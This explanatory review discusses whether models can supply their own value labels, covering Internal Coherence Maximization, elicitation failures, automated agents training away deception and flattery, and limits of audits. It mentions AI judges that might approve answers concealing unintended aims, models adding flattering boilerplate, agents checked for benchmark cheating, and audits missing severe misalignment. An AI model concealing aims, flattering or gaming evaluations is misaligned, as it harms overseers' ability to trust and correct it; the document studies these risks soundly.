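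Optimists think a model needs very little outside help with values, because it has already learned from its training text what people praise and condemn. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, say that pretrained models have rich representations of ideas such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so later training only has to draw them out. On this view, a sentence or two can tell the judge which norm to apply. Detailed human labels might even be worse than a short instruction, since people make mistakes that a model can learn to imitate or exploit.

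*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for this view. Several self-improvement methods favour sets of answers that are likely to occur together under the pretrained model. The paper argues that this model is the best practical guide to which sets of answers are plausible, because pretraining uses the largest available sample of data. It calls the self-improvement step unsupervised but describes the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

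Critics reply that the same text also contains flattery and prejudice. Suppose a judge treats a fluent apology as a sign of honesty. It will favour fluent apologies in every kind of conversation, training will make them more common, and the next version of the judge will probably have the same preference. This is the shared-error objection applied to values, where errors are harder to find because people can't check value judgments by calculation. In a mild example from Constitutional AI, too much training on AI feedback led the model to add boilerplate assurances that the user was valued.

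More seriously, the model may have acquired aims its developers didn't intend. As a judge, it could approve answers that advance or conceal those aims, and training would then pass the aims on. Some critics therefore want models only to point out flaws, leaving the final judgment to people.

The disagreement is partly about facts. A model given a short standard may apply the idea its developers intended or a different one that fits the same words.

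### Labels that agree with one another

Wen and colleagues tested the optimists' view with a method they call *Internal Coherence Maximization*. It starts with a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together. Each set of labels gets a score:

α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

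The first part is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow a single idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty, the search can settle on giving every claim the same label, since those labels are easy to predict.

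The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks one claim at a time, gives that claim the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck with early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the finished labels.

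They used Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. These are the percentages of test claims that the trained models labelled correctly:

| Task | Labels from outside | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Helpful and harmless responses | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

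The outside labels were the correct answers in every row except the third, where they came from human annotators. That row is the most relevant to values. A model trained on its own labels matched the majority opinion of four people slightly better than one trained on the labels of single annotators. This is evidence for the optimists, because people set the standard and the model did not see their opinions. But 68 percent agreement is not very high when guessing would get 50.

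The contradiction rule was essential for this task. Without it, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. On common misconceptions, the search usually worked without the rule. Wen and colleagues still think predictability contributes most to the method's success, but someone replicating the work reported in an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that consistency seemed to matter much more.

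Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels agreed with the sun-lover's preferences no more often than random guesses would. The word "sun" was familiar to the model, but nothing in the instruction indicated that it mattered. In their terms, the wanted idea was not *salient*, meaning that the model did not readily connect it with the task.

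One more sentence about the sun would probably have solved this problem, which supports the optimists' view that a short standard can do a lot. Adding a sentence would not help someone who can't put her values into words or doesn't realise that the model has interpreted her words differently from how she meant them.

A misleading idea that is more salient than the right one is more dangerous than no idea at all. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for this and found no technique that performed reliably on all their challenges. Every method they studied did worse when some prominent feature other than truth was present, and many were overconfident on normative questions. They add that earlier tests, which used idealised datasets, may have been too optimistic, and that failures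 could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels.

In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. They had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on those labels. The assistant they then trained by reinforcement learning against this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

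The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model did the scoring in an earlier version of the experiment. So the higher safety score could mean that the assistant was safer, or that it was closer to what a related model rates as safe. Wen and colleagues say people are still needed to check that a model interprets a written standard as intended.

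### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and saw one another's results.

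The rules prohibited training on text from the agents or any larger model, so 74 percent of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed used the small model's own output. One approach to reducing deception had the small model answer a question under neutral conditions, then trained it to give the same answer when a user pressed it to lie.

Each problem had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

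(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark got no credit for improving the others. The agents knew the target benchmarks and saw their scores after each attempt, but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout.

On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

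The small model supplied much of the training text, but the loop was far from closed because benchmarks made by people determined which changes counted as improvements. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This counts against the view that one short standard is enough, at least when training can exploit the way a particular test measures that standard.

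Fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks, language models graded others, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' work for cheating. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an auditing tool called Petri to create scenarios meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then scored the resulting conversations. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. These audits were a fresh test because nobody had used them to select the methods, but Sonnet could judge good behaviour by some of the same standards as the agents.

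Although the trained model improved on the chosen measures, it followed instructions less accurately than before on all ten problems. On five of them, its instruction-following score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The safeguard against lost ability did not reject these methods because it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a final experiment, a slightly weaker model trained a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that worries critics. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set raised the early version's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same Petri score that was used to measure success, so this is weaker evidence than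 the results on hidden benchmarks.

Audits can also miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but it knew what to test for only because of the incidents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the same difficulty for automated researchers, which can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. If a judge's values are wrong in a way nobody has noticed, nobody will have built a benchmark for that error either.
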